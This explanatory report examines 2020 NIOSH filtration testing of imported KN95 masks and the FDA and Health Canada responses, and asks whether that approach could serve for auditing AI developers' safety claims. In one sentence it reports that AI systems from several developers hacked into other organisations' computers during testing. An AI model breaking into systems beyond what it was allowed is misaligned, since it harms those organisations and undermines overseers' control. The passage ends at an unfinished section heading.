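# Can the testing that exposed failing KN95 masks serve as a model for auditing AI safety claims?

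## What the masks promised, what AI developers promise, and who checks

AI developers publish claims about how safe their systems are. In an audit, someone outside the company checks whether such a claim is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes an industry of such auditors, describes their job as verifying developers' safety and security claims and comparing developers' practices with relevant standards, using information the companies do not publish.

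Regulators have done similar work on physical products for much longer, and one case from the COVID-19 pandemic is simple enough to serve as a model. In 2020 a US government laboratory tested imported masks, most of which were claimed to meet a Chinese standard that required them to stop at least 95% of test particles. Many did not meet it, and regulators in the United States and Canada acted on the results. The claim was a single number that a machine could measure in minutes, and the product was disposable. Whether the same procedure could work on an AI safety claim depends on how the two cases compare, starting with what mask sellers and AI developers promise.

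### Respirators, face masks and the 95%

A respirator is a tight-fitting mask that filters the air its wearer breathes in. Its filtration efficiency is the percentage of test particles that the material stops. An N95 respirator must stop at least 95% of very small particles, about 0.3 micrometres across (Andrews, Kiederer and Casey, *Understanding Filtering Facepiece Respirators*, 2022), and a good one often stops more.

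Filter ratings are easier to compare by counting the particles that get through. Of every 1,000 particles that reach the filter, a 99% filter lets through 10 and a 95% filter lets through 50. A 90% filter lets through 100, twice what a 95% claim allows, even though the two ratings sound close. A 50% filter lets through 500, ten times what the claim allows.

KN95 is the Chinese class corresponding to N95, and Project N95, a supplier of protective masks, gives the same 95% filtration minimum for both. According to CDC's *Community Respirators and Masks*, respirators that follow international standards such as KN95 may not have quality assurance as rigorous as US approval requires. Only manufacturing controls prevent a maker from producing one excellent batch and one useless batch under the same name.

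A mask can also pass a filtration test and still protect a particular person poorly, because air that leaks in at the nose or cheeks bypasses the filter. Most KN95s have ear loops, which may not hold the mask against the face as tightly as the head straps typical of approved N95s.

A face mask comes with no such promise. FDA's *N95 Respirators, Surgical Masks, Face Masks, and Barrier Face Coverings* describes it as a covering for the nose and mouth that may or may not meet any filtration level and is meant to limit what the wearer spreads to others. In the 2020 rules, the term covered products sold without any claim to filter 95% of particles. Respirators and face masks therefore differed partly in what their sellers claimed, and an importer could reclassify a product by changing its label, as Canadian regulators soon asked some importers to do.

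### Approval before sale, surveillance after it

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), part of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), tests and approves the respirators that American workers wear. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including the respirators that hospital staff use. Health Canada, the federal health department, regulates medical devices in Canada. It asked companies to stop selling certain KN95s as respirators (*Important safety information for certain respirator masks*, 2020).

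In normal times, NIOSH checks a respirator before its maker may sell it as approved, a system known as pre-market approval. NIOSH inspects the submitted respirator for defects, tests it and examines how the factory controls quality. Approval matters commercially because US workplace rules require employers to provide NIOSH-approved respirators. After granting approval, NIOSH continues to audit both factories and finished products.

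Market surveillance works in the opposite order. Officials check products that are already on sale or are entering the country, and they have power to act on the failures. The European Union relies on it heavily. *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025), a guide for European inspectors, explains that companies can put non-food goods on the market without asking a surveillance authority first, though they remain responsible for meeting the law. The inspectors then follow four steps:

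1. They choose which products or companies to target, usually by weighing how likely harm is and how bad it would be.
2. They take samples.
3. They assess whether the samples comply, which may mean asking the company for its technical documents.
4. They discuss the findings with the company and decide what to do.

The authorities inspect selectively. They may respond to a complaint or an accident, or plan an inspection on their own initiative.

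Approval before release keeps bad products away from users but also delays good ones, which is hard to defend in an emergency. Surveillance after release lets products reach users quickly, but some people will have used the bad ones by the time an inspector finds them.

In early 2020 the United States moved a long way from approval towards surveillance. Demand for N95s had outrun supply, and the CDC recommended that health care settings also use respirators that NIOSH had not approved, if they claimed to meet similar standards from one of seven countries or jurisdictions. Andrews, Powers and colleagues (2021) set out the sequence in *Respiratory Protection in a Time of Crisis*. The FDA issued a first emergency authorization on 24 March 2020 and a separate one for respirators made in China on 3 April. Shortly afterwards nearly 90 Chinese manufacturers were on the authorized list. Makers still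 had to meet set criteria to join it, but none of these products had been through NIOSH's own approval process. Over about seven weeks that spring the NIOSH laboratory received 253 inquiries about respirators from China, and it began testing them in response to the public concern.

### How an AI system reaches its users

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the model on data. An AI system is the model plus what surrounds it, such as standing instructions, filters that block some requests or answers, and tools like a web browser, so two systems that share a model can behave differently.

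Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download these open-weight models, run them on their own computers and alter them, as happened with R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Once copies circulate, the developer has no practical way to recall them.

Other developers keep the weights and sell access through an API, which lets buyers send requests to a model on the provider's computers and get answers back. Most people use AI in a third form, a consumer product such as ChatGPT, where the company adds its own instructions and filters to a model and can change any of them overnight.

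Companies also have internal models, which they use themselves but have not released, so nobody outside can buy or download them. These routes overlap. A developer may use a model internally for months, give a few chosen partners early access, and only later put it into an app.

The law on ordinary products offers a rough guide to which of these count as being on the market. The EU regulation on market surveillance (European Union, 2024, consolidated text) counts any supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the recipient pays. By the same reasoning, a company supplies a product whether it gives away an open-weight model or charges for an API. An internal model has not been supplied to anyone, so an inspector whose powers begin only once a product is on the market would never see it, even if it were the company's most capable model.

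### What a safety claim is

A safety claim is a public statement by a developer or seller that an AI system has a certain safety property, poses a low level of risk, or has passed certain checks. One example is "the model refuses to help people make biological weapons". Another is "outside experts tested this model before release", which describes the checking but not the results.

The most detailed claims appear in system cards, documents that developers publish with a new model to report the results of their evaluations. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Risk reports are broader documents in which a company argues that the danger from its models is acceptable, given their capabilities and its safeguards. They may also cover internal models. Advertising and product pages contain the shortest and usually the vaguest claims, with words like "safe"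 or "responsible" and no reference to a test.

The KN95 claim was very modest compared with any of these. It set a threshold for one property, which people knew roughly how to measure. It left out much that a buyer might care about, especially fit. AI developers often make much broader claims, about behaviour across millions of future conversations.

### Who checks AI claims in late 2026

AI developers mostly check their own safety claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) puts this strongly, stating that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". The mask case suggests that an independent test is one run by a party the maker does not control, on a sample the maker did not pick. An assessor chosen by the developer may do honest and skilled work, but both know that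 the developer can choose a different one next time.

Governments also test AI models, so the checking is not left entirely to the companies. Britain does this through its AI Security Institute, and the United States through a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A few companies have also let outsiders examine unreleased models and internal records.

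These bodies have no assured supply of AI models to test. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reported in September 2026 that the British institute would not get access to new models from the two companies, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Another obstacle was the White House, which wanted a US review before any British one because the developers are American, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). NIOSH did not have this problem with masks, because hospitals and state governments that already had them could mail in ten.

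Early in November, NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) described the American centre as having no permanent leader and as having stopped publishing reports. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Later that month, the centre did request public comment on a draft guide to evaluating uplift, the extra ability a person gains by using an AI system, which was announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Advice on how to run a test is useful, but buyers need published results to know whether a particular product passed.

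The US government has set up a separate scheme for hacking risks. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, directs national-security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. If a model crosses a secret threshold, the government asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the model is first released to "trusted partners", firms that get it early. Taking part is voluntary. The White House completed a framework for testing models' hacking powers in August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. It had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

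Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so that no outside expert can catch a mistake. The mask case suggests that the secrecy matters more than the double role. NIOSH also writes its own test procedures and decides which respirators pass, but its filtration procedure is public. Other laboratories can use it to run the test themselves, as Andrews and colleagues point out, whereas outsiders who doubt a classified result cannot repeat the test.

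Jake Taylor, who established the US centre and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that AI capabilities are growing quickly while the capacity to check them is not. He calls the widening gap "verification asymmetry". One of his examples is a run of disclosures in the summer of 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked into other organisations' computers during testing. He compares this with an OpenAI system's new mathematical results, which came with proofs that other people could check. Developers have no equivalent of a proof to attach to a safety claim. Taylor proposes a set of public, standardised testing tools, which is close to what NIOSH had for filters.

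*Frontier AI Auditing* favours private auditors, partly to keep companies from "grading their own homework" and partly to avoid depending wholly on governments for expertise and speed. The mask programme is some evidence that governments can provide both, since a government laboratory finished its first test a week after the April authorization. But that laboratory already had the machine, the procedure and years of practice with almost the same product.

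The mask programme consisted of a claim specific enough to be proved false, a way to obtain the product, a test, a judgement about how much a few samples showed, and action against the failures. Which of these steps can an auditor repeat on an AI system? An open-weight model is easier to obtain than a mask, but an internal model is currently almost impossible to obtain without the company's consent.

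## How NIOSH tested the masks and what it found

NIOSH shortened its N95 filtration procedure for the imported masks so that each test used fewer masks and took less time. Andrews and colleagues, who worked on the programme, explain that the short version measured only filtration. NIOSH skipped its usual checks on breathing resistance, which is how hard it is to inhale and exhale through the mask, and did not inspect the factories.

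### Who sent in the masks

NIOSH offered to test imported respirators that other people already had, and asked them to send a small sample. It bought none itself at first. *Is your N95-style mask failing you?* (Foxcroft, Elnaka and Tomlinson, 2021) later reported on 14 brands that CBC News bought from Amazon and from shops, three masks of each.

Up to 6 May, state governments requested 29% of the tests, health care providers 24%, and employers outside health care 21%. Most of the other requests came from first responders, federal agencies, universities and local governments. Each sender supplied at least ten units of the mask and filled in a form with the maker's name, the model and the standard the mask was supposed to meet.

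NIOSH turned away testing requests from manufacturers, distributors, importers and suppliers. This kept companies with masks to sell from picking out their ten best for testing. In its public list of results, *NPPTL Respirator Assessments to Support the COVID-19 Response*, NIOSH also told makers and sellers not to use the results in claims about their products or to influence buyers.

The senders still chose which masks to send. Some told NIOSH that they had drawn masks at random from their stock, and others had taken whatever was available. Their choices could bias the results in either direction. A hospital might send masks because they looked flimsy, while a state might send some from a large order that it had good reason to trust. The share of tests that failed is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many masks in the country were bad.

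After the FDA shortened its list of authorized masks on 7 May 2020, it agreed with NIOSH to watch imports from China more closely. NIOSH revised its procedure to use larger samples and put more emphasis on drawing them at random. Federal agencies requested 47% of the tests between 7 May and mid-August, up from 5% of the earlier tests. Outside senders still chose which masks to submit, though, and Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that NIOSH could not guarantee a random sample.

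### Ten minutes in the machine

A laboratory worker sealed the mask's exhalation valve, if it had one, and put the mask in an automated filter tester. The machine blew air carrying very fine particles through the material at 85 litres a minute, roughly the flow of someone breathing hard, and measured what got through. The median particle was about 0.075 micrometres across. The figure usually quoted for N95s, 0.3 micrometres, is roughly the median by mass for much the same mixture, and it is larger because a few large particles carry most of the mass.

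Each mask stayed in the machine for ten minutes, and NIOSH kept the worst reading. Some filters get worse as the test goes on, so a reading taken only at the start would overstate their efficiency. NIOSH's *NPPTL COVID-19 Response*, a report on the NAFY Protective Mask, includes the individual readings. The first unit let through 85.4% of the particles at the start and 92.4% at its worst, so NIOSH recorded a filtration efficiency of 7.6%. The opening reading alone would have given it 14.6%. The third unit let through 15.2% at the start and never more than that, so NIOSH recorded 84.8%.

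NIOSH then gave the sender a formal report, sent the results to the FDA, and published them online with the maker's name, the model and photographs. The whole process took less than a week from the day the masks arrived, and usually no more than 48 hours. By the end of April, less than three weeks after it started testing, the laboratory had completed about 80 tests.

### Why NIOSH gave no average

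For each model, NIOSH published the highest and lowest filtration efficiency among the units tested, but deliberately left out the mean. Andrews and colleagues explain that a mean fairly summarizes a model only if its units are made to a consistent quality, which nobody could assume about these masks.

The NAFY masks show how badly a mean could have misled buyers. The sender supplied thirty units with the same label, and they fell into three separate clusters:

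| Units | Filtration efficiency |
|---|---|
| 12 | 7% to 12% |
| 8 | 26% to 38% |
| 10 | 79% to 85% |

The mean of all thirty units is about 40%, but no unit scored between 39% and 78%. A buyer who saw only the mean would have expected mediocre masks, but the box held some that were nearly useless and some that stopped about four in five particles. NIOSH tested the units in three groups of ten, and the group means would have been 57%, 35% and 28%, as if from three different products. From the published figures, 6.8% and 84.8%, a buyer could at least see that the masks varied widely.

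One torn or crushed mask can set the minimum, so the maximum is a useful check. If even the best of ten masks falls far below 95%, a single damaged mask cannot be the reason.

### What 356 tests found

Between 10 April and 17 August 2020, NIOSH completed 356 tests, each on at least ten units with the same label. It sorted the tests by whether all, some, or none of the units filtered more than 95% of particles.

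| Result | Up to 6 May | 7 May to 17 August | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units above 95% | 35 (33%) | 104 (41%) | 139 (39%) |
| All units below 95% | 42 (40%) | 82 (33%) | 124 (35%) |
| Some above, some below | 28 (27%) | 65 (26%) | 93 (26%) |
| Tests | 105 | 251 | 356 |

At least one unit fell short in 217 of the 356 tests (61%). The tests included masks other than KN95s. The packaging cited only GB2626, the Chinese standard that covers KN95 masks, in 234 tests, and both GB2626 and the European standard EN149 in 61 more. Most of the rest cited EN149 alone or GB19083, a different Chinese standard.

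The standard on the packet was a rough guide to how well the masks performed. In the tests after 7 May, NIOSH found that all units passed in 77 of the 175 tests (44%) of masks labelled with GB2626 alone. For masks labelled with both the Chinese and the European standard, all units passed in only 9 of 39 tests, and every unit failed in 22. On these figures, a buyer would have done better to treat the double label as a warning than as extra assurance. GB19083 masks did best, with all units passing in 9 of 10 tests, though that is a small sample.

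The masks that filtered well also varied less from unit to unit. In tests where every unit passed, the best and worst units differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 22 points in tests where every unit failed. Results were most uniform in a test of thirty units that all filtered between 99.94% and 100%, and least uniform in a test of ten units that shared a label but ranged from 5.3% to 92.05%.

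The mixed results are perhaps the most troubling for a wearer. A hospital that tests one mask from a box will throw the box away if every mask is bad, but if only a quarter are bad, it may test a good one and hand out the rest.

### Did the masks get better?

Results improved somewhat after 7 May. The share of tests in which every unit passed rose from 33% to 41%, and the share in which every unit failed fell from 40% to 33%. NIOSH suggests that its published results may have contributed to the improvement by making people more aware of the problem.

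That is plausible, but several other things changed at the same time. The FDA had just removed 57 respirators from its list, partly because of the early tests. Federal agencies had replaced states and hospitals as the main senders of masks, and they may have sent different kinds. New factories had also had a few more months to fix production problems. Any of these changes could have raised the pass rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase was due to the testing programme.

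Chance could also explain the difference. If both sets of tests had been random draws from a market that never changed, the share of clean results would still differ by eight points or more about one time in seven. On the other hand, larger samples make a clean result harder to get, because each extra unit could be a bad one, so the change in sampling may have hidden part of a real improvement.

### A second laboratory in Boston

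Researchers at Harvard and MIT got similar results with different equipment (Plana, Tian and colleagues, 2021, *Assessing the filtration efficiency and regulatory status of N95s and nontraditional filtering*). They went through the stocks of major teaching hospitals in Boston and found more than 100 makes and models of mask, many of them donated. Such a hospital normally stocks only a handful. Hospital staff picked 19 of the most common models for testing, and the researchers added six kinds of KN95 that had arrived in bulk without a maker's name.

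The testers cut a square of material from each mask, fixed it across an air duct and counted the particles on both sides. The apparatus was simple enough for a university to build from ordinary parts.

| Type | Samples | Mean filtration efficiency | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| N95 | 15 | 98.0% | 1.2 |
| FFP2 (European) | 4 | 99.3% | 0.5 |
| KN95 | 33 | 81.1% | 33.6 |

The N95 row shows that the home-made apparatus could pass a good mask. If the N95s had failed too, the equipment would probably have been at fault. The KN95 row also shows why NIOSH distrusted averages. With a mean of 81% and such a large standard deviation, the group included many masks that worked very well and some that hardly worked at all. One unmarked KN95 had a negative efficiency because more particles came out of it than went in, so the mask was shedding material into the air.

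Four of the KN95 models had been on the FDA's original list. The two that the FDA later removed failed the Boston group's tests, and the two that it kept passed. Four models is a very small sample, but the agreement is reassuring because the Boston group used its own masks and apparatus.

Plana and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. One person ran all the tests and knew which mask was which. The masks were a non-random sample from one city. The figures are also relative, although results for ten masks tested on the group's own apparatus correlated closely (0.89) with those from a commercial laboratory. The study supports NIOSH's finding that many imported masks filtered badly and that quality varied enormously. Neither the study nor NIOSH's results can show how common bad masks were across the United States.

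### The mask that filtered 1%

One number from the programme travelled much further than the rest. In May 2020 Kwon, in *Canada Orders Recall of Chinese-Made KN95 Masks... Filtration Efficiency Only 1%*, reported that some KN95s had filtration rates as low as 1%. (The "recall" in that headline was milder than it sounds, since Health Canada left the products on the market under a new label.)

The headline figure is real, but it comes from one unit. NIOSH tested ten units of the "Efficient Nursing Protective Mask", sold under the name of Guangdong Nafei Industrial Holding, and measured filtration efficiencies from 1.10% to 10.50%. The worst unit let through 989 of every 1,000 particles, and the best let through 895, while a 95% claim allows 50. All ten units fell far short of the claim, so the headline did not depend on a single damaged mask. However, it used the most extreme result on NIOSH's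 list, where no other product's minimum is below 5%.

This mask became the most famous bad KN95 of 2020, but it may not have been sold as a KN95. NIOSH's list does not record which standard each product cited, and this product's name does not include "KN95", though many others do. The NAFY mask, which carried the same company's name, cited the European standard.

The report number, 2020-78.8, is one of ten on NIOSH's list that run from 2020-78.1 to 2020-78.10, which suggests that one sender submitted all ten models together. Only one model had every unit pass. Four had mixed results, and five, including the Nafei mask, had every unit fail. If one sender did submit them all, that sender had either made very poor purchases or deliberately looked for suspicious masks.

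### Whose masks were they?

NIOSH's list has two parts, separated by a notice about counterfeits, and the Nafei mask is in the second part. NIOSH had learned that forgers were copying many legitimate Chinese manufacturers' products, and several manufacturers had told it that they had not made the products listed under their names. In the notice, NIOSH warns that some of the poor results came from counterfeits and that it "has no way of verifying which products are counterfeit and which are authentic".

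A mask's place in the second part of the list is a reason to doubt who made it, but doesn't prove that it is fake. NIOSH gives no rule for which products it placed there, and one of them is a 3M 1860, a well-known American respirator, whose units all filtered more than 99%.

The same name can appear in both parts with very different results. Shanghai Dasheng's DTC3X mask filtered at least 97.85% across ten reports in the first part. In the second part, masks with the same maker's name and model number filtered as little as 21.30%. Plana and colleagues found a DTC3X among the known or suspected counterfeits in the Boston hospitals. Results for the Purvigor brand also varied. One Purvigor KN95 filtered at least 98.85%, while another, listed after the notice, filtered between 69.80% and 74.20%. *KN95 Test Results* (2020), a list that includes tests run at MIT, gives 73.4% for a Purvigor mask.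 The two laboratories got similar results for such a mask, but their measurements could not establish who had made it.

One company, the Chinese medical supplier Ryzur, publicly disputed NIOSH's finding that a mask bearing its name filtered at most 33.9% of particles. According to Mackin, in *COVID*, Ryzur replied that the tested product was "an extremely low quality counterfeit", cited a German test that put its own respirator above 98%, and hired American lawyers. Both tests could be correct if they were of different products. To find out, someone would have had to trace the masks back through every dealer to a factory, or compare them with units taken from Ryzur's production line. NIOSH did neither, and its programme was not set up to do so.

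Buyers could seldom tell from the packaging whether a mask was good or bad. Plana and colleagues found masks with no maker's address, website or model number, and masks stamped with approval marks from several countries. They regard any mask that claims several different approvals as fraudulent. But some KN95s with almost no markings filtered well. American N95s carry an approval number that buyers can look up, although forgers sometimes copy those numbers too.

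A nurse with a box of masks in front of her hardly needed to know who had made them, because those were the masks she would be wearing, but a regulator who wanted to punish the manufacturer did. NIOSH published the manufacturer's name as it appeared on the packet, which warned buyers quickly but probably embarrassed some companies for forgeries they hadn't made. That trade-off was reasonable in an emergency, and NIOSH was open about it.

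### Why masks failed, and what a failure proved

Andrews and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the poor results. Some companies had only just started making respirators and may not have had time to set up proper quality control. Good filter material was scarce, so manufacturers may have bought worse material to keep production going. And some products were counterfeits, with forged documents or a stolen name.

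The NAFY readings fit the idea that the material varied. The machine also measured each mask's resistance to airflow. The twelve worst units had very little, between 2.4 and 3.3 millimetres of water, while the ten best had between 6.6 and 12.7, so masks with the same label apparently had different filters inside. The results also run in pairs, with units 1 and 2 nearly alike, then 3 and 4, and so on, perhaps because the sender took two masks from each packet. Filtration tests cannot show whether the masks came from a struggling manufacturer using up leftover fabric or a forger filling one kind of packet with masks from several workshops, because either would produce this pattern.

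NIOSH could not be sure that its samples were random, so each result applied only to the units it had tested. It measured only filtration, so a mask that passed could still fit badly and was not equivalent to an approved N95. NIOSH also did not know what had happened to the masks after they left the factory, so it could not distinguish a badly made mask from a good one damaged by careless storage or shipping.

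NIOSH used an American procedure on masks mostly labeled as meeting a Chinese standard, and it said its results could not confirm whether a mask met the standard on its label. A failed test therefore did not strictly prove the seller's claim false. This is a serious limit when results are close. Units of one KN95 from Anhui Changli filtered between 94.73% and 95.74% of particles, so a small difference in method could have put all of them on the same side of the 95% threshold. But the two standards require nearly the same filtration, and no plausible difference in method would raise a mask's result from 10% to 95%.

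## How the FDA and Health Canada acted on the results

NIOSH could warn a hospital that its masks were bad, but the FDA decided which imported respirators American hospital staff could use, and it kept a public list of them. On 3 April 2020, it opened the list to respirators made in China. On 7 May, after four weeks of NIOSH results, it removed most of them. Health Canada acted within days, but it left the failing masks on sale and asked companies to stop calling them respirators.

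### Three ways onto the American list

The FDA left Chinese-made masks out of its March authorization because it feared that some were fraudulently marketed as KN95s, according to AIHA's *FDA Reissues Emergency Use Authorization for Respirators from China*, which covers a talk by the FDA official Suzanne Schwartz. The agency later allowed them when respirators from other countries could not meet the demand.

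The legal standard for emergency authorization is low. The FDA had to conclude that the respirators "may be effective", that their benefits outweighed their risks, and that hospitals had no adequate approved alternative. A Chinese-made respirator could get onto the list in any of three ways. The FDA (2020) rewrote two of them in its letter of 7 May to manufacturers and hospitals.

| What the FDA relied on | From 3 April | From 7 May |
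|---|---|---|
| The maker's record | The maker held a NIOSH approval for another respirator | Much the same |
| Another regulator | A regulator outside China had authorized the mask | Chinese authorizations also counted, if the FDA could verify them |
| Test results | An independent laboratory's reports showed that the mask met its standard | For masks already listed this way: NIOSH tested the mask by 21 June, and every unit filtered at least 95% |

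A manufacturer with a NIOSH approval had already satisfied NIOSH about another product. If another regulator had authorized a mask, that regulator had examined the mask or at least its paperwork. Test reports gave the FDA much weaker evidence, because the manufacturer or importer submitted them and the FDA reviewed only the documents.

### Why the FDA stopped accepting test reports

NIOSH found that many of the masks listed based on test reports filtered less than 95% of particles, and it told the FDA. The FDA then removed every mask that had qualified through test reports alone, "regardless of whether they passed or failed the NIOSH testing". This FDA wording appears in GBCA's *Not All Filtering Facepiece Respirators Provide Adequate Respiratory Protection*.

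Counts of the removals differ, partly because some sources count products and others count companies. AIHA puts the number of products removed at more than 70. Health Canada's internal briefing *The US FDA revises the eligibility criteria for some filtering facepieces* (2020) cites press reports that the number of listed manufacturers fell from about 80 to 14.

This hurt companies that made good masks, and it took some usable respirators away from hospitals during a shortage. But the FDA now knew that both good and bad masks came with satisfactory reports, so it could learn very little from a report about a mask that NIOSH had not yet tested. If it had waited for each mask to fail, nurses would have kept wearing the untested ones.

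### How a bad mask gets a good report

A test report may be forged, but even a genuine one can be useless to a buyer. The laboratory may have tested a sample that the manufacturer picked, or one made before good filter material ran short. An importer may have attached a report on one factory's masks to a shipment from another. Even if the laboratory did its work honestly and well, nobody independent had checked that its sample matched the masks on sale. There is similar reason to doubt an AI safety evaluation when the developer picks and pays the evaluator.

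Quality rules for factories normally make it more likely that the next batch will resemble the one the laboratory tested. The FDA had waived these rules, and even in its stricter May letter it exempted the listed respirators from its good manufacturing practice requirements, which cover design, production, packaging and storage. The waiver got masks to hospitals faster, but it also made a good test result in March weak evidence of the quality of a mask made in April.

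Under the FDA's new rule on test results, its staff would take masks from lots that importers had already brought into the country, or work with the manufacturer to sample a shipment when it reached an American port. NIOSH would then test the masks. To get back on the list, the manufacturer had to send the FDA a web link to its result on NIOSH's site, so a doctored copy would have been useless. The FDA also stopped accepting applications from importers.

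The FDA later reauthorized some of the masks it had removed. At least nine makers have a model that is listed in FDA's *Respirator Models Removed from Appendix A* (2020) and appears again, under the same model number, on the final authorized list in FDA's *Revoked EUAs for Non-NIOSH-Approved Disposable Filtering Facepiece Respirators*. Winner Medical lost authorization for three models in May and regained it for two of them. Huizhou Huinuo regained authorization for its 9501A but not its 9501B. The FDA judged models rather than companies, which made sense when one company's products could differ so much.

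The new rule left a gap because a respirator could still join the list based on its maker's NIOSH approval or another regulator's authorization, without first passing a NIOSH filtration test. The FDA had widened this gap by accepting certificates from Chinese provincial and municipal authorities. As safeguards, the FDA had to verify the certificates, and it made every shipment of respirators from China subject to random sampling and NIOSH testing. It could also remove a listed mask that no longer qualified, after giving the manufacturer notice.

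### Detention at the border

In July 2020 the FDA began naming products that its import staff could hold without examining the shipment. *Import Alert 89-18* (2024) lists 33 Chinese firms. The earliest entries date from 7 July 2020, two months after the FDA revised its list of authorized masks. For all but one firm, the alert gives the lowest filtration efficiency measured.

Those figures run from 6.80%, for Nafei masks, to 94.76%, for a KN95 from Qingdao Orphila. The worst Nafei unit let through 932 of every 1,000 particles, and the worst Orphila unit let through 52, two more than a 95% claim allows. Six of the listed products had a worst unit between 94% and 95%. FDA staff could detain every listed product on the same terms. A single threshold is quick to apply and leaves importers little to argue about, but it treats a mask that narrowly fails the same as one that barely works.

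One legal charge in the alert is that a product's quality falls "below that which it purports or is represented to possess". The charge therefore depends on both the seller's claims and the mask's performance. An importer could answer it by supplying a better mask or by claiming less for the existing one.

### Two versions of relabelling

In the United States, a company could sell a removed respirator as a face mask if it met the conditions of a separate emergency authorization. FDA's *FAQs on the Emergency Use Authorization for Face Masks (Non-Surgical)* explains that the FDA authorized these masks only to stop wearers from infecting other people, not as protective equipment. To get a detained shipment released, an importer had to apply to the FDA, label the product as a face mask, and drop any claim that it was a respirator or surgical mask.

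Hospital staff who already had the removed respirators could use them in the same lesser role, according to the American Hospital Association's *FDA* (2020). But hospitals were also cleaning used respirators for reuse, and the FDA warned that the approved cleaning systems might not work reliably on the removed models, according to the Kansas Hospital Association's *FDA Non-NIOSH Approved Respirators*.

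Health Canada began by asking importers and distributors to stop selling the failing respirators, tell their customers, and relabel the stock as face masks. Its *Medical Device Respirator recalls* (2020) explains that Canadian regulations treat this as a recall because the new label corrects a device that does not meet a claim about its effectiveness.

Health Canada described the recalls as voluntary, but it also told companies with an import and distribution licence that they could not import or distribute masks that had failed NIOSH's tests unless they relabelled them. Its deputy minister told Parliament that it had cancelled one KN95's authorization on 9 May (openparliament.ca, 2020). In the May briefing, Health Canada listed site visits and seizures among its other options. It concluded that relabelling "addresses the risk", since people could still use the masks where they did not need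 95% filtration.

Relabelling suited this product unusually well because the danger came largely from how people used the masks when they believed the label. A nurse might lean over a coughing patient, for example. With an accurate label, she would choose another mask for that job, and the old one could still go to a visitor in the waiting room. Nobody had to redesign the masks or destroy stock, and the relabelled masks were still useful as face masks in a pandemic.

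The regulators assumed, though, that even the worst masks still had a lesser use. Health Canada's relabelling list includes the Nafei mask behind the 1% headline, and the claim on the new label was so weak that almost any mask could meet it. NIOSH had measured how well the Nafei mask stopped very fine particles, which is a poor guide to how well it would catch the larger droplets from a wearer's cough. The mask may have caught those droplets adequately, but the filtration test could not show whether it did.

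After the emergency authorization ended in 2021, the FDA advised against relabelling leftover respirators as face masks because the country now had enough face masks. Its *FAQs on the EUAs for Non-NIOSH Approved Respirators During the COVID-19 Pandemic* suggest sending the leftovers to non-medical users, such as construction firms, or to other countries in need. A product sold only for a non-medical purpose did not need the FDA's authorization, so a seller could leave the FDA's system by advertising the product only for non-medical use.

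### Masks that a new label could not reach

A new label in May came too late to help a hospital worker who had worn a bad KN95 in April. The Chinese list had been open for nearly five weeks by then, and the masks were disposable. Some masks also carried the claim on the fabric, which a sticker on the box can't correct once someone has taken the mask out. In a criminal case over fake N95s, American prosecutors alleged that the maker had embroidered "N95" on the masks themselves.

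Both regulators depended on companies to pass on information. The FDA required manufacturers to tell importers the conditions of the authorization and to ensure that hospitals received a letter in English about the product. Health Canada asked importers to contact their customers. An importer might have had poor records and little reason to look for more if it had bought masks only once, during a shortage, from a dealer it barely knew.

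By February 2021, Health Canada's recall list contained 186 products, but only 19 entries named a Canadian importer or distributor that had confirmed handling the product and begun a recall. The other 167 products may never have entered Canada, since Health Canada drew heavily on American test results, or they may have entered through companies it had not found. The list does not distinguish between these possibilities or record how many masks the companies relabelled.

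The Nafei mask is one of the 167, so the list gives no sign that anyone sold it in Canada.

### Canada's use of American tests

Health Canada used NIOSH's results, so it could act two days after the FDA without first setting up its own programme to test masks on the market. In June it added results from other laboratories. But a result from an American sample applied to a Canadian shipment only if both contained the same product, and with so many counterfeits, a shared name was weak evidence that they did. Health Canada gave ten lot numbers for one N95 on its list, which let buyers check a particular box, but most entries have only a maker and a product name.

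The two regulators sometimes disagreed. In mid-February 2021, Lanshan Shendun's SD-KN95 and a KN95 from Guangzhou Powecom were both on the FDA's authorized list and on Health Canada's list of masks for relabelling. Either regulator could have been wrong, or both could have been right if they were judging different batches, or if one was judging a genuine mask and the other a counterfeit. A buyer who looked up either mask by name would have got opposite advice from the two regulators' websites.

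### The 9.9 million masks that Canada kept back

The Public Health Agency of Canada checked the masks that the Canadian government bought rather than relying on American results. Before sending them to the provinces and territories for front-line health workers, its staff looked for faults in design and manufacture and had the KN95s tested for filtration. They checked donated supplies the same way. The agency did not send front-line workers any product whose quality it could not vouch for.

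By 12 May 2020, the agency had found 9.9 million KN95s that did not meet its technical requirements. Health Canada reported that most of the protective equipment and medical supplies the government had received did meet them, but it gave no total for KN95s, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from the 9.9 million. Not all of those masks necessarily failed a filtration test, because inspectors normally test a sample and reject the whole lot, and they could also have rejected masks for visible defects.

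This was probably the most protective step that either country took. The agency had the masks in its own warehouses, so it could stop them before anyone wore them, without needing an importer's cooperation or every customer's address. It could do this only because it was the buyer. KN95s that provinces, hospitals and shops bought for themselves got no such check, and Health Canada asked provincial authorities and health care institutions to go through their own stocks.

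### How the emergency list ended

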